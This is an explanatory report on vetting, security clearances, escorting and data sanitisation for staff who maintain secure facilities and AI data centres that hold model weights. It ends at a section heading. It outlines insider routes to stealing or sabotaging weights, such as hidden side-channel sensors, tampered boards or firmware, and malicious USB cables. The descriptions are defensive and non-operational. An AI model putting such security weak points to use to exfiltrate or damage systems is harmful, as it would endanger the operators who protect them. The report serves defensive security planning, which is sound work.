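# Vetting and access control for staff who maintain secure computing facilities

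## Who maintains secure computing facilities and what they can reach

A secure computing facility is a building, or part of one, whose operator restricts entry because the machines inside hold information that others want to steal. Governments have processed classified data in such facilities for decades. In the United States, the strictest kind is the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building that the government has accredited for its most closely held intelligence. AI companies now have a similar need to protect the model weights in their data centres. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

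Both kinds of facility need constant upkeep. Power supplies fail, pumps leak and circuit boards burn out, and the people who repair them often have to stand beside what the facility protects. Maintenance staff, in the broad sense, are everyone who keeps a facility running, including guards, cleaners, and administrators who never enter it. Hardly any of them need to see the protected information, but their work takes them to where it is.

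### Why weights are worth guarding

*Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on data centres, described model weights as massive matrices that developers keep mostly in data centres and sometimes still on researchers' laptops. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they contain the result of everything expensive about making a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (its structure before training), which it may be possible to work out from the weights.

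Frontier models take up terabytes of storage. RAND considered this an advantage for defenders, since a copy that large is easier to notice. Size offers less protection against someone already inside the building, because a portable drive can hold several terabytes and a ten-gigabit network link moves one terabyte in about 13 minutes.

No technician is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that ranked among the best of its day, citing press reports about a Meta model and a Mistral one. The case for worrying about maintenance staff therefore rests on what they can reach, since there are very few known incidents. The lack of public cases is weak reassurance, because many of the national security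 experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What each group can reach

The concern is that someone who maintains the facility could be an insider. NPSA's *People risks for owners* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes, and it expressly includes contractors and supply-chain partners. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define insiders mainly by betrayed trust and note that most known insiders turned against their organisation after they joined. Some insiders act on their own account, while others have been bribed or threatened by an outsider, so a loyal electrician with debts is as much a concern as a spy who applied for the job.

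An insider can copy or alter what a machine stores, or stop the machine from working. Maintenance trades differ considerably in which of these they could do.

Electricians and cooling engineers spend much of their time outside the data hall, the room where the racks of servers stand. They work in switch rooms, battery rooms, generator yards and chiller plant, where there are no model weights to copy. But they can cut a power feed, or let a hall overheat until the machines shut down. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, and the affected stores had to discard stock. An engineer with a key to the plant room could do much the same to a data hall by hand.

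The plant and the data hall are also less separate than they look on a floor plan. Many accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, are liquid-cooled through pipes that run to the rack, so cooling engineers work there. Power cables run to the rack too. RAND lists side-channel attacks among its attack methods. In these, an attacker infers what a machine is doing from signals it leaks, such as electromagnetic emissions. Someone who installs power equipment is well placed to hide a sensor that picks up those signals. However, RAND's experts differed widely on how feasible such attacks are, so it would be a mistake to assume that every electrician is likely to steal model weights.

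Server technicians have the most direct physical access because they open the machines and change drives, memory, cables and boards. A stolen drive is close to useless if it is encrypted and the keys are stored in a separate system. Running machines are harder to protect because accelerators can hold weights unencrypted while they compute. Confidential computing hardware keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator should be unable to read it, but even its commercial threat models exclude physical attacks (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). A technician can also fit a tampered part, which is much harder to spot than a missing one.

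Equipment makers' engineers come less often, usually for faults that the site's own technicians cannot fix. They reach the same racks and bring their own diagnostic tools, spare parts and firmware (the low-level code built into hardware), which the site may have no good way to check. This gives them an unusually good opportunity to alter a machine. They may also take the faulty part away.

Remote administrators can do the most damage without entering a room. Outside service providers often manage data-centre infrastructure remotely, and NPSA warns that their connections can give access to the core of a data centre's operations. An administrator with full control of the servers may be able to copy the weights, change them or shut everything down. An administrator whose account covers only the cooling controls can reach roughly what a cooling engineer can, provided the networks are separate.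 WilmerHale therefore advises owners to switch remote access off by default and to keep power, cooling, building controls and tenants' systems on separate networks.

Guards and cleaners don't work on the machines, but they go almost everywhere, often at night. A guard controls who gets in and watches the cameras, so the main danger is that he lets in an intruder or looks away. A cleaner can leave behind something like the $180 USB cable that RAND mentions, which can give an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into. Guards and cleaners can't easily copy terabytes of data themselves, but they can help someone who can, and they need no skill to unplug equipment.

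Construction crews are easy to forget because they mostly work before there is anything to steal. But they see the layout, cable routes and alarm wiring, and they could install a weak door or hide a device inside a wall. NPSA warns owners that mistakes during design and construction can affect the security of the finished building, and tells them to share sensitive design information only with people who need it. Some crews return for a refit when the neighbouring halls are in use.

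### Who employs them

Data-centre operators tend to have few staff of their own on site. According to NPSA, customers' engineers also work there, maintaining the customers' equipment, and contractors handle guarding, cleaning and maintenance. When an AI developer rents its computing, even more employers are involved.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computers for AI, is a good example. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, Microsoft accounted for about 67% of its revenue that year, while OpenAI has committed to pay it up to about $6.5 billion and Meta up to about $14.2 billion, both through 2031. CoreWeave leases or licenses its existing data-centre space, and the trade publication Bisnow named Digital Realty, Flexential, Chirisa and Lincoln Rackhouse among its landlords. The company tells investors that it does not control the operation of these buildings, and that under some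 leases it may not control the generators or fuel tanks either. Some sites need extensive retrofitting by construction crews before its equipment can be installed. Its accelerators all come from NVIDIA because its customers' contracts specify them. CoreWeave has begun to develop its own sites, starting with a joint venture in New Jersey, so some sites may involve fewer outside companies.

In an arrangement like this, the developer typically employs the researchers and some of the administrators who work with the model. The cloud provider employs or hires the server technicians. The building owner looks after power, cooling and the front gate, and subcontracts much of that work. The division varies from lease to lease. CPNI's *The data hall*, guidance from NPSA's predecessor, says that customers who rent entire halls are usually responsible for their own security there, which in effect creates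 a second perimeter inside the landlord's. A shared hall is riskier for the customer because people it does not know may have access to the same room, as NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* (2023) cautions.

The developer stands to lose the weights, but it may have a contract only with the next company down the chain. CoreWeave says that it reviews the security of its landlords' data centres but cannot guarantee that their measures will be enough against a cyberattack. Annual reports list a wide range of possible risks, so this warning is not evidence of bad security at any site. The statement about who controls the buildings is more informative because it describes what the leases provide.

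NPSA advises applying the same personnel security measures to contractors as to direct employees and, where that is impossible, assessing the risk and finding alternatives. It warns that companies hire contractors in a hurry and feel pressure to skip the checks, and that contracts roll over for years with little or no fresh screening. Contract income can also be irregular, which gives some people a motive to steal, and a contractor's first loyalty may lie with another firm. WilmerHale recommends settling by contract which of the owner, operator, cloud provider and tenant approves access and deals with incidents.

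### How strong the attacker is

Ordinary office precautions for cleaners can be enough against amateur attackers, but not against a foreign intelligence service. RAND's report introduced a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, that grades an AI system's protection by the attackers it could probably stop. The scale draws on interviews with 32 experts, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

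| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Physical access to the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | The normal protection of a cloud provider's site |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
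| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | More guards, a meticulous log of all access, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision for everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |

Maintenance staff become a central concern at SL3. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. From SL3, the organisation has to monitor and secure its full supply chain, in which RAND specifically includes air conditioners. By SL5, all visitors are supervised, however trusted they are.

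RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are best read as informed judgement, and RAND says its benchmarks are not a compliance standard.

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. It estimates that SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for SL5 sooner, in 2028 or 2029. On either timeline, developers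 will be running valuable models for some years in buildings that fall short of SL5, and those buildings will need repairs.

### A failed board

Suppose an accelerator board fails in a rack that holds the weights of a leading model. The developer owns the weights, a cloud provider owns the rack, and a third company owns the building. The provider's technicians cannot fix the fault, and the manufacturer's engineer who can fix it has no clearance.

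An administrator, perhaps in another city, moves the work to other machines and shuts down the faulty one. A guard checks the engineer's name against a list. The engineer walks past several other racks, slides the machine out, disconnects the coolant, swaps the board, loads new firmware and switches the machine on to test it. Then the engineer leaves with the dead board.

Several of these steps could go wrong. The new board or its firmware might contain a hidden change. The test might need a connection to the network that carries the weights. Any permanent storage on the old board keeps its data after the power goes off, although the accelerator's working memory soon loses its contents. Expensive hardware also sits idle until the work is done, which tempts people to cut the checks short.

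Security managers have a few basic tools for a visit like this. Personnel vetting means checking a person's identity, history and reliability before and during access. A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. Even a cleared person sees only what the job requires, a rule known as need to know. The engineer needs the fault report, but not the name of the model the rack was running. An escort is an authorised person who accompanies and supervises someone who isn't allowed to be there alone. Two-person integrity is stricter, because it forbids anyone, however senior, to be alone with the protected asset. Most of these tools were developed to protect classified information, which a private company's model weights ordinarily are not, so someone has to decide how far to apply them to weights.

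A site can handle the engineer's visit in four broad ways, and it can combine them. Under government clearance with escorts, the state investigates the people who work in the facility, and one of them watches the uncleared engineer throughout the repair. Under vetting by the employer, the companies involved run their own checks and decide whether the engineer may enter. Under government checks that stop short of a clearance, officials search records that a private employer cannot see, then advise on the engineer without granting access to classified information. Finally, designers can build the facility and its machines to require less trust in staff, so that even a hostile engineer would find little to copy or damage.

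## Clearing staff through the government

Government clearance is the most intrusive of these arrangements and the hardest for a private company to obtain. In the United States, the process for contractors follows 32 CFR Part 117, the regulation for companies that work with classified information. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

A cloud provider may want to run servers for the Defense Department that will hold information classified Secret, the American level between Confidential and Top Secret. Before a technician at the provider can open one of those servers, the government has to clear the provider and then the technician.

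### Clearing the company

A facility clearance is a government decision that a company may hold or work with classified information. Despite the name, it belongs to a company, not a building. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, current to 16 July 2026, the provider cannot apply for one itself and needs a sponsor, which can be either the agency that awards the contract or a company that already holds a facility clearance. If the provider has to see classified information to bid, the sponsor can start the process during bidding.

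An oversight agency then examines the provider. For the Defense Department and many other agencies, this is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The government must have a legitimate need for the company to have access. The company must be organised under American law, located on American territory and have a record of lawful dealing. DCSA also looks at foreign ownership, control or influence, which can disqualify a company unless it agrees to measures that contain the risk.

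The company's senior manager, its facility security officer (who directs security from day to day) and the official who runs its insider-threat programme need clearances at the same level as the company's. Majority shareholders and others with influence over the contract must either obtain clearances or accept formal exclusion from the classified work, and the board must confirm any exclusion in writing.

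Even then, the provider needs separate approval of its safeguards before it can keep classified material on its premises, and another authorisation for the computers that will process the information. Afterwards, it must inspect its own security at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify to the government that the inspection took place.

### Clearing the technician

The contract specifies the level of classified information involved, and the provider works out which employees need access to it to do their jobs. A technician who opens servers full of secret data does, but an electrician may not, because he can replace a breaker in the switch room without seeing anything classified. Companies must limit clearance requests to the minimum the contract requires, and may not use them to build up what the regulation calls a "cache of cleared employees".

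The technician proves that she is a US citizen, since non-citizens can get only limited access, and only rarely. She gives her fingerprints and fills in the Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about where she has lived and worked, her relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Her company's security officer checks that the form is complete, but may not share her answers within the company or use them for anything else. The company can submit the request before a new hire's first day if she has accepted a written job offer and will start within 45 days of becoming eligible.

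Investigators then check what the applicant wrote. The regulation has one tier of investigation for Confidential and Secret and a deeper one for Top Secret and the most closely held intelligence. Secret cases rely heavily on searches of criminal, credit and other records. For Top Secret, investigators normally also interview the applicant and people who know her, and some agencies add a polygraph. DCSA is trying to automate parts of this work. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's own claim that checks are faster and quotes an official who described using AI "to make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human".

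The next stage is adjudication, in which an official decides whether giving the technician access is clearly consistent with national security. The official applies the thirteen national guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Most of them leave a lot to the official's judgement. Large unpaid debts count against an applicant, for instance, but less so if they came from a divorce or a lost job and she has been paying them off. The official has to consider the person as a whole and resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

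If the answer is yes, she signs a non-disclosure agreement with the government in front of a witness. She can then see Secret information if she has a need to know it.

The clearance process can take a long time, so DCSA may grant temporary eligibility, which people in the field still call an interim clearance, while the investigation continues. It can do so only if nothing adverse has turned up so far. Temporary eligibility normally lasts no more than a year. The government can withdraw it if something damaging emerges, and the staff member cannot appeal.

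### Keeping and losing a clearance

For decades, investigators reviewed cleared staff only at fixed intervals, typically every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Someone could run up gambling debts or be arrested in the second year, and the government might not find out until the next review unless somebody reported it. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018, replaces those reviews with continuous vetting. Automated systems check criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records throughout a person's period of access. When they produce an alert, DCSA staff first check whether it is accurate and concerns the right person. If it looks serious, investigators gather more facts and an adjudicator decides whether the person keeps the clearance.

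Continuous vetting picks up only what somebody has recorded in a database, so the rules also require people to report what they know. Cleared employees must report certain events in their own lives. The provider must report adverse information about them, though not rumour, and any contact that suggests a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. American courts have long protected contractors from defamation claims over reports that the government requires. An ordinary employer that passed similar suspicions to a customer could not count on that protection.

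If the government suspends or revokes the technician's eligibility, the provider must immediately cut off her access to classified information, wherever she works. In most Defense Department cases, a contractor's employee can contest a refusal or revocation before an administrative judge. The technician can also lose access without being under suspicion, because the contract ended or she moved to other work. If she later needs access again, another agency should normally accept her earlier investigation, provided it was thorough enough for the new post.

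Britain has a comparable system of levels. The lowest is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, under which the employer checks identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. It isn't a clearance. The next levels are the Counter-Terrorist Check, Security Check and Developed Vetting. Security Check corresponds roughly to an American Secret clearance and Developed Vetting to Top Secret. The Counter-Terrorist Check has no close American equivalent. It can cover people who need unescorted access to sites at risk of terrorist attack, even if they never handle secrets, so it suits maintenance staff better. British applicants need a sponsor too.

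### Why a commercial data centre falls outside the system

Every stage of the American clearance process depends on classified information, and model weights in a commercial data centre ordinarily aren't classified. The executive order on classification allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A developer that trains a model with its own money for its own customers therefore has no classified contract. It cannot sponsor itself for clearance, and its technicians cannot apply as individuals.

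Some developers do have a government customer. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* mentions that in spring 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the Commerce Department's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also let the department test models in classified environments. Such work can justify clearances for the employees who do it, but it is a poor basis for clearing the people who maintain a separate commercial data centre, because they don't need classified information for the government's work. The ban on stockpiling cleared employees seems to rule out using one contract to vet everyone else.

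Clearing staff is harder when they work for a chain of employers, because a company may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, not for its subcontractors' staff. If a developer rents from CoreWeave, then CoreWeave, the landlord, NVIDIA and the firms that supply guards or repair the chillers could each need a facility clearance. A cleared company can sponsor the next company down the chain, but each would still need its own reason to see classified information, as well as cleared managers and acceptable owners. A small cooling contractor might reasonably decide that the contract wasn't worth the effort.

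Clearances usually depend on contracts, with one exception. The Department of Homeland Security can clear people at private companies that run critical infrastructure, so that it can share classified information about cyber threats with them. The department itself takes on duties similar to those of the company's security officer. This could help a developer's or cloud provider's head of security, but because its purpose is to share information, it isn't an obvious way to vet large numbers of server technicians.

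### What changed in 2026

The main candidate for clearing staff through the government is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in early June. He gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting" and improving the physical security of data centres. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* describes the effort as voluntary.

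Help with vetting could mean anything from a briefing on how foreign services recruit to a search of intelligence files. The memorandum's public text doesn't mention clearances or sponsorship, but it provides for a classified annex, so it may not be the whole policy. In mid-July, about six weeks after the memorandum, the regulation still barred a company from applying for its own facility clearance.

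The memorandum also calls for a plan to commission AI computing facilities with high security requirements for the government's own use. If those facilities handle classified work, the ordinary clearance rules would cover their maintenance staff from the start. That would help a developer only for the models it moved there.

Congress has approached AI security through procurement. Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, explains that section 1513 of the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires, and to impose it on contractors that develop, store or host that AI. The definition of AI includes model weights. A developer may keep the same weights it supplies to the Pentagon in a commercial data centre, so the requirements could extend to that facility too. They would still be contractual security requirements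 and would not give the developer a right to have its staff cleared.

Another bill would strengthen the National Security Agency (NSA), which could plausibly help. In July 2026 the House intelligence committee approved legislation that would write the agency's AI Security Center into law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The White House had already said that the NSA would take part in the new partnerships through the centre.

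### The case for extending clearances

Gekker and colleagues propose adapting both facility and personal clearances for private AI developers and their contractors. They start from how little an ordinary employer can find out. Standard commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment. Clearance investigators also look at financial stability, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, patterns of mental health treatment and social media, any of which might show signs of pressure. For example, a technician with a clean record and a genuine CV may have a brother whom a foreign government can threaten.

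They give two examples of what ordinary checks can miss. In the first, North Korean operatives obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps company laptops running so that workers abroad appear to be local. In the second, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. The North Korean cases are more relevant here, because a remote administrator may also never meet an employer in person. Fingerprints and a proper identity investigation would make this kind of fraud much harder, although a careful private employer could also prevent a lot of it. The Google case shows that the threat is real, but not whether an investigator would have predicted the theft.

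Developers are aware of the problem. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that people using false identities had sought jobs there. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know what to look for, but they can no longer legally search the government's records.

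Lying about a foreign bank account on the government's questionnaire can also be a federal crime with a sentence of up to five years, while the usual penalty for telling a private employer the same lie is losing the job. The threat of prosecution may deter someone who has something to hide but isn't a committed spy. It will do less to deter an agent who already expects a long sentence if caught, though the law gives prosecutors a charge that is easier to prove than espionage.

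Another benefit is access to classified threat intelligence. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is recruiting at a particular firm of chiller engineers, it may be unable to warn the data centre properly unless someone there has a clearance. Gekker and colleagues argue that developers without vetting arrangements can't receive such intelligence or bid for classified contracts. This is a strong argument for clearing a few security managers at each company, but a much weaker one for clearing the technicians, who could follow an instruction to keep a certain firm out without knowing the reason.

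Facility clearance might do more to secure maintenance work than investigating individuals, though Gekker and colleagues give this little emphasis. It requires each company to disclose who owns it, appoint a responsible security officer, run an insider-threat programme and submit to government reviews. If the landlord's subcontractors had to obtain these clearances, they would at least have to answer questions from someone with authority.

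Gekker and colleagues accept that some elements won't transfer to unclassified work. They want developers to have access to trained facility security officers, who would need new courses and support services. They also warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research, make an employer less attractive and leave too much depending on a few people. The last risk is familiar in maintenance, where a broken pump that only two people at a site are allowed to touch can't be repaired while both are away.

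### How highly experts ranked the idea

Gekker and colleagues rank government background checks tenth in their list of the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The checks had the eleventh-highest score, but they moved up a place because the list leaves out a higher-scoring proposal for auditing AI companies, which already appears in the list of the ten most important priorities. Background checks are not on that second list.

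The scores came from a workshop of 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Each rated proposals for importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide, and took the average. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each proposal would take, and the researchers counted the projects already under way. They then calculated:

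Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Background checks scored 24.2 for importance and 0.48 for cost-effectiveness. A cheap proposal can score well on cost-effectiveness even if it matters less. The most cost-effective idea, an online hub of security resources, scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness but only 8.75 for importance.

The ranking shouldn't carry much weight. The conversion makes a 5 worth ten times as much as a 4, so one expert switching from 4 to 5 would have raised the average by at least six points. The tenth-ranked proposal scored 35.2, so two such switches would have put background checks in the top ten. The experts also disagreed more about background checks than about the average proposal.

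A more basic reason for caution is that the experts rated "mechanisms for background checks for sensitive personnel", which someone could score highly while opposing formal clearances. The same panel ranked sharing threat intelligence with developers second for importance, at 46.75. So the results are better evidence that experts want the government to help developers than that they want it to clear staff such as electricians.

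### State power over private hiring

If the government clears the people who work in a private data centre, it can also refuse to clear them. A developer would have to keep a refused technician out even if it trusted her, and she may have little work she can do without entering the data hall.

Recent events support this worry. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had reportedly also suggested barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models altogether, before industry objected.

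Requiring clearances would give the government another way to pressure developers, because a company keeps its facility clearance only while it needs classified information. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to temporary exceptions. Reuters reported that Anthropic was not part of the Pentagon's spring agreements and was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. If every technician at a developer's main data centre needed a clearance that depended on a defence contract, a similar dispute could leave the developer unable to staff the data centre.

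The government already has a good deal of power here, as the June letter showed, and published rules would restrain it. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based vetting would let American developers keep recruiting the best researchers while protecting national security. An applicant who faces published guidelines and can contest a refusal is better placed than one who loses access because of a letter to her employer. Gekker and colleagues likewise call for a basis in statute, standard criteria for which companies must comply, and transparent enforcement. They say it is still an open question how the president would designate those companies.

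These safeguards would protect individuals fairly well against arbitrary refusals, but they wouldn't stop the government from using a contract as leverage over a whole company. To prevent that, Congress would have to separate sponsorship from procurement, so that a developer kept its clearances because of what it was protecting, whether or not the Pentagon was a customer. Limiting the requirement to the few posts with access to model weights or the ability to shut down a site would also help. If Congress simply extended the present contract-based system to commercial data centres, the objection would be a good reason to oppose the change.

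### Who could replace the failed board

Suppose the government sponsored every company involved in the repair described earlier and treated the rack like a server holding Secret information. The manufacturer's engineer has no clearance, so he couldn't work on the machine alone. The cloud provider's cleared technician could open it alone if the site had given her unescorted access and didn't require two people. But she doesn't know how to fix the fault. The administrator who moves the work to other machines would also need a clearance, even if he did it from another city.

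Only a cleared engineer from the manufacturer could do the whole repair alone. Even temporary eligibility requires an application and some initial checks, so the manufacturer would need to have obtained its facility clearance and put that engineer forward for clearance well before the board failed. Otherwise, the site would have to leave the rack switched off or let the uncleared engineer in with someone watching him.

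## Escorting people who lack a clearance

Government facilities often let uncleared engineers in under supervision. Many of the detailed American rules for this appear in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each safeguard, or control, has a basic text and optional enhancements that make it stricter. Agencies select the ones that suit a system and fill in blanks, such as who must approve an exception. A private developer can use the same controls to protect model weights, but ordinarily must do so only if a government contract requires it.

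### Who may work on the machine

The basic form of MA-5, the control on maintenance staff, requires an organisation to keep a list of the firms or people it has authorised to do maintenance, and to check that anyone working without an escort has permission to be there. The organisation must also name members of its own staff to supervise anyone who lacks that permission. These supervisors need permission to be near the system and enough technical competence to oversee the work.

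The list stops a stranger in maintenance overalls from talking his way in. Drawing it up also makes the operator decide, before anything breaks, which outside firms it trusts. NIST recognises that a manufacturer's engineer may have to come at very short notice. In that case the organisation can assess the risk and issue temporary credentials, perhaps for a single visit.

The first enhancement, MA-5(1), covers maintenance staff who lack a clearance or aren't American citizens. *Maintenance Personnel*, from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the current wording. Someone who is fully cleared, authorised for the system and technically qualified must escort and supervise these workers. Before the work starts, the organisation's staff must wipe all volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. They must also remove or disconnect all permanent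 storage and lock it up. If they can't do this for a component, the organisation must use alternative controls it has developed for the purpose.

FedRAMP's Class C baseline, one of its standard sets of requirements, requires only that people who lack a clearance be escorted. A cloud provider can therefore meet this part of the baseline without removing the data from a machine before they work on it. That would be a poor choice for a server that holds model weights, because the escort would have to pay attention the whole time. If the provider removes the data first, the escort can look away for a minute without exposing it.

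Other enhancements apply to classified systems. MA-5(2) requires maintenance staff to be cleared for the most sensitive information on the system, and MA-5(3) requires them to be American citizens. MA-5(4) allows cleared foreign nationals to work only on systems that allied governments own and operate, alone or jointly with the United States.

Read literally, MA-5(2) bars uncleared engineers even if they are escorted. An older Defense Department rule, still available online as STIG Viewer's *PRMP-2 Maintenance Personnel*, shows how a clearance requirement can be combined with escorting. Maintenance staff normally need a clearance for everything on the system, but the responsible official can make exceptions if a fully cleared and technically qualified escort watches and records the work. Cleared engineers also need an escort unless they are authorised to enter the facility and use the system.

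A separate control, PE-2(3), governs who may be in the facility without an escort. The organisation can require a clearance for all the information in the system, formal approval for access to all of it, a need for access to all of it, or a condition of its own. If it chooses need for access, it must escort even a cleared technician whose job involves only part of the information. Thiergart and colleagues set their own condition, which is the top level of their vetting scheme, and add two-person integrity.

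The number of escorts an operator needs depends on where it draws the facility's boundary. If it treats the whole building as the facility, it has to escort or authorise every electrician who works in the switch room, even though no model weights are stored there. If it draws the boundary at the door of the data hall, it needs far fewer escorts but must find another way to stop someone from sabotaging the power supply. The second boundary seems more sensible for most commercial sites, provided the operator also controls entry to the plant rooms.

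### Emptying the machine first

Sanitisation means removing information so thoroughly that nobody can retrieve or reconstruct it. Staff can sanitise a drive by overwriting it, destroying its decryption key, or destroying the drive itself. An AI server's volatile memory, which includes the working memory of its main processors and accelerators, should clear soon after a technician switches the server off. The technician can then remove the drives and lock them in a cabinet.

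NIST offers an optional safeguard called dual authorisation, which requires two technically qualified people to take part in wiping a drive. This catches honest mistakes and makes it harder for someone to claim to have wiped a drive that still holds data. Organisations can also rotate the pairs to make collusion less likely.

The rule is awkward to apply to a large AI cluster because it covers all the memory and storage "within the system", and a training cluster may consist of thousands of servers working as one. No operator will wipe them all to replace one board. In practice, staff have to disconnect the faulty server from the network, clear its memory and storage, and treat it as a separate system. The machines in the next rack still hold the weights, so someone needs to lock that rack and keep the engineer away from it.

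Operators also can't be sure they have erased all the data from some components. NIST lists flash memory embedded in boards among the media that resist ordinary sanitisation, and removing the chip may be impractical. MA-5(1) requires alternative controls in cases like this, but NIST lets the organisation decide what they are. An operator could keep the board on site, or have the engineer give instructions while a cleared technician does the work. It could also move the server to a repair room that contains nothing else worth stealing.

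Sanitisation does little to stop sabotage. An engineer who opens a server with no data on it can still install a tampered part, and the server will hold data again the next day. The escort is there partly to prevent this, which is much harder than stopping someone from reading a screen.

### The plumber's escort and the engineer's escort

A plumber who comes to fix a leaking pipe over a data hall has no reason to touch a server. His escort has to keep him away from the racks, make sure no screens show sensitive information, and notice if he leaves anything behind. The escort doesn't need to understand plumbing to do this.

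An engineer servicing an accelerator has to open the server, attach tools and load software, and a saboteur would do the same. The escort therefore needs to know whether the fault calls for each cable or firmware file the engineer uses, and has to be willing to stop the engineer if it doesn't. In its notes on MA-5, NIST says that supervisors need technical competence for work on the system itself and access authorisation for work on or near it. It doesn't specify how much competence is enough.

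MA-5(5) covers people who work near the computers on unrelated tasks, including cleaners and the staff who maintain the building's plant. They need access authorisation if they work unescorted.

Intelligence Community Directive 705 sets the basic rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details. Cleared staff must accompany uncleared visitors at all times and keep them under observation. The facility's security officer briefs the escorts on their duties and decides how many visitors each one can handle. Lights, signs or another warning alert people working inside that an uncleared person is present.

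The specifications are stricter for telephones and other unclassified telecommunications equipment that supports the SCIF. An engineer without the right clearance needs an escort who is technically knowledgeable and has formal access to the facility's most closely held intelligence. Although the equipment is unclassified, someone could turn a telephone into a microphone.

Other parts of the specifications would also be useful in a data centre. Operators should use cleared maintenance staff as far as possible, and must control computerised diagnostic equipment so that classified data doesn't end up on it. Firefighters and paramedics can enter in an emergency with whatever escort is practical. If they see classified information, they sign a statement about it afterwards where feasible. A data centre needs to settle this exception in advance, because delaying firefighters to find an escort would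 put lives at risk.

These specifications date from July 2021. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence updated the SCIF standards in 2025. It describes the update as the largest change in 15 years, with significant additions on radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats. Anyone building a new facility would need the updated rules, though the basic duties of an escort are unlikely to have changed much.

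AI hardware makes it harder to separate maintenance trades from technical staff, since cooling engineers and electricians also work at the racks. If one of them hid a sensor in new equipment, an escort who had never seen that equipment wouldn't notice it. It would be safer to assign a technically qualified escort whenever someone works inside a rack or installs equipment that nobody will open again for years.

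A written record helps if suspicion arises later. The old Defense Department rule calls for the visitor's name, employer and clearance, the system involved, the escort's name, the start and finish times, and a summary of the work. *MA*, an online copy of NIST's maintenance controls, also suggests recording which components the engineer removed or replaced. If a batch of boards turns out to contain tampered chips, the operator can use that record to identify which servers to check.

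### Maintenance from a distance

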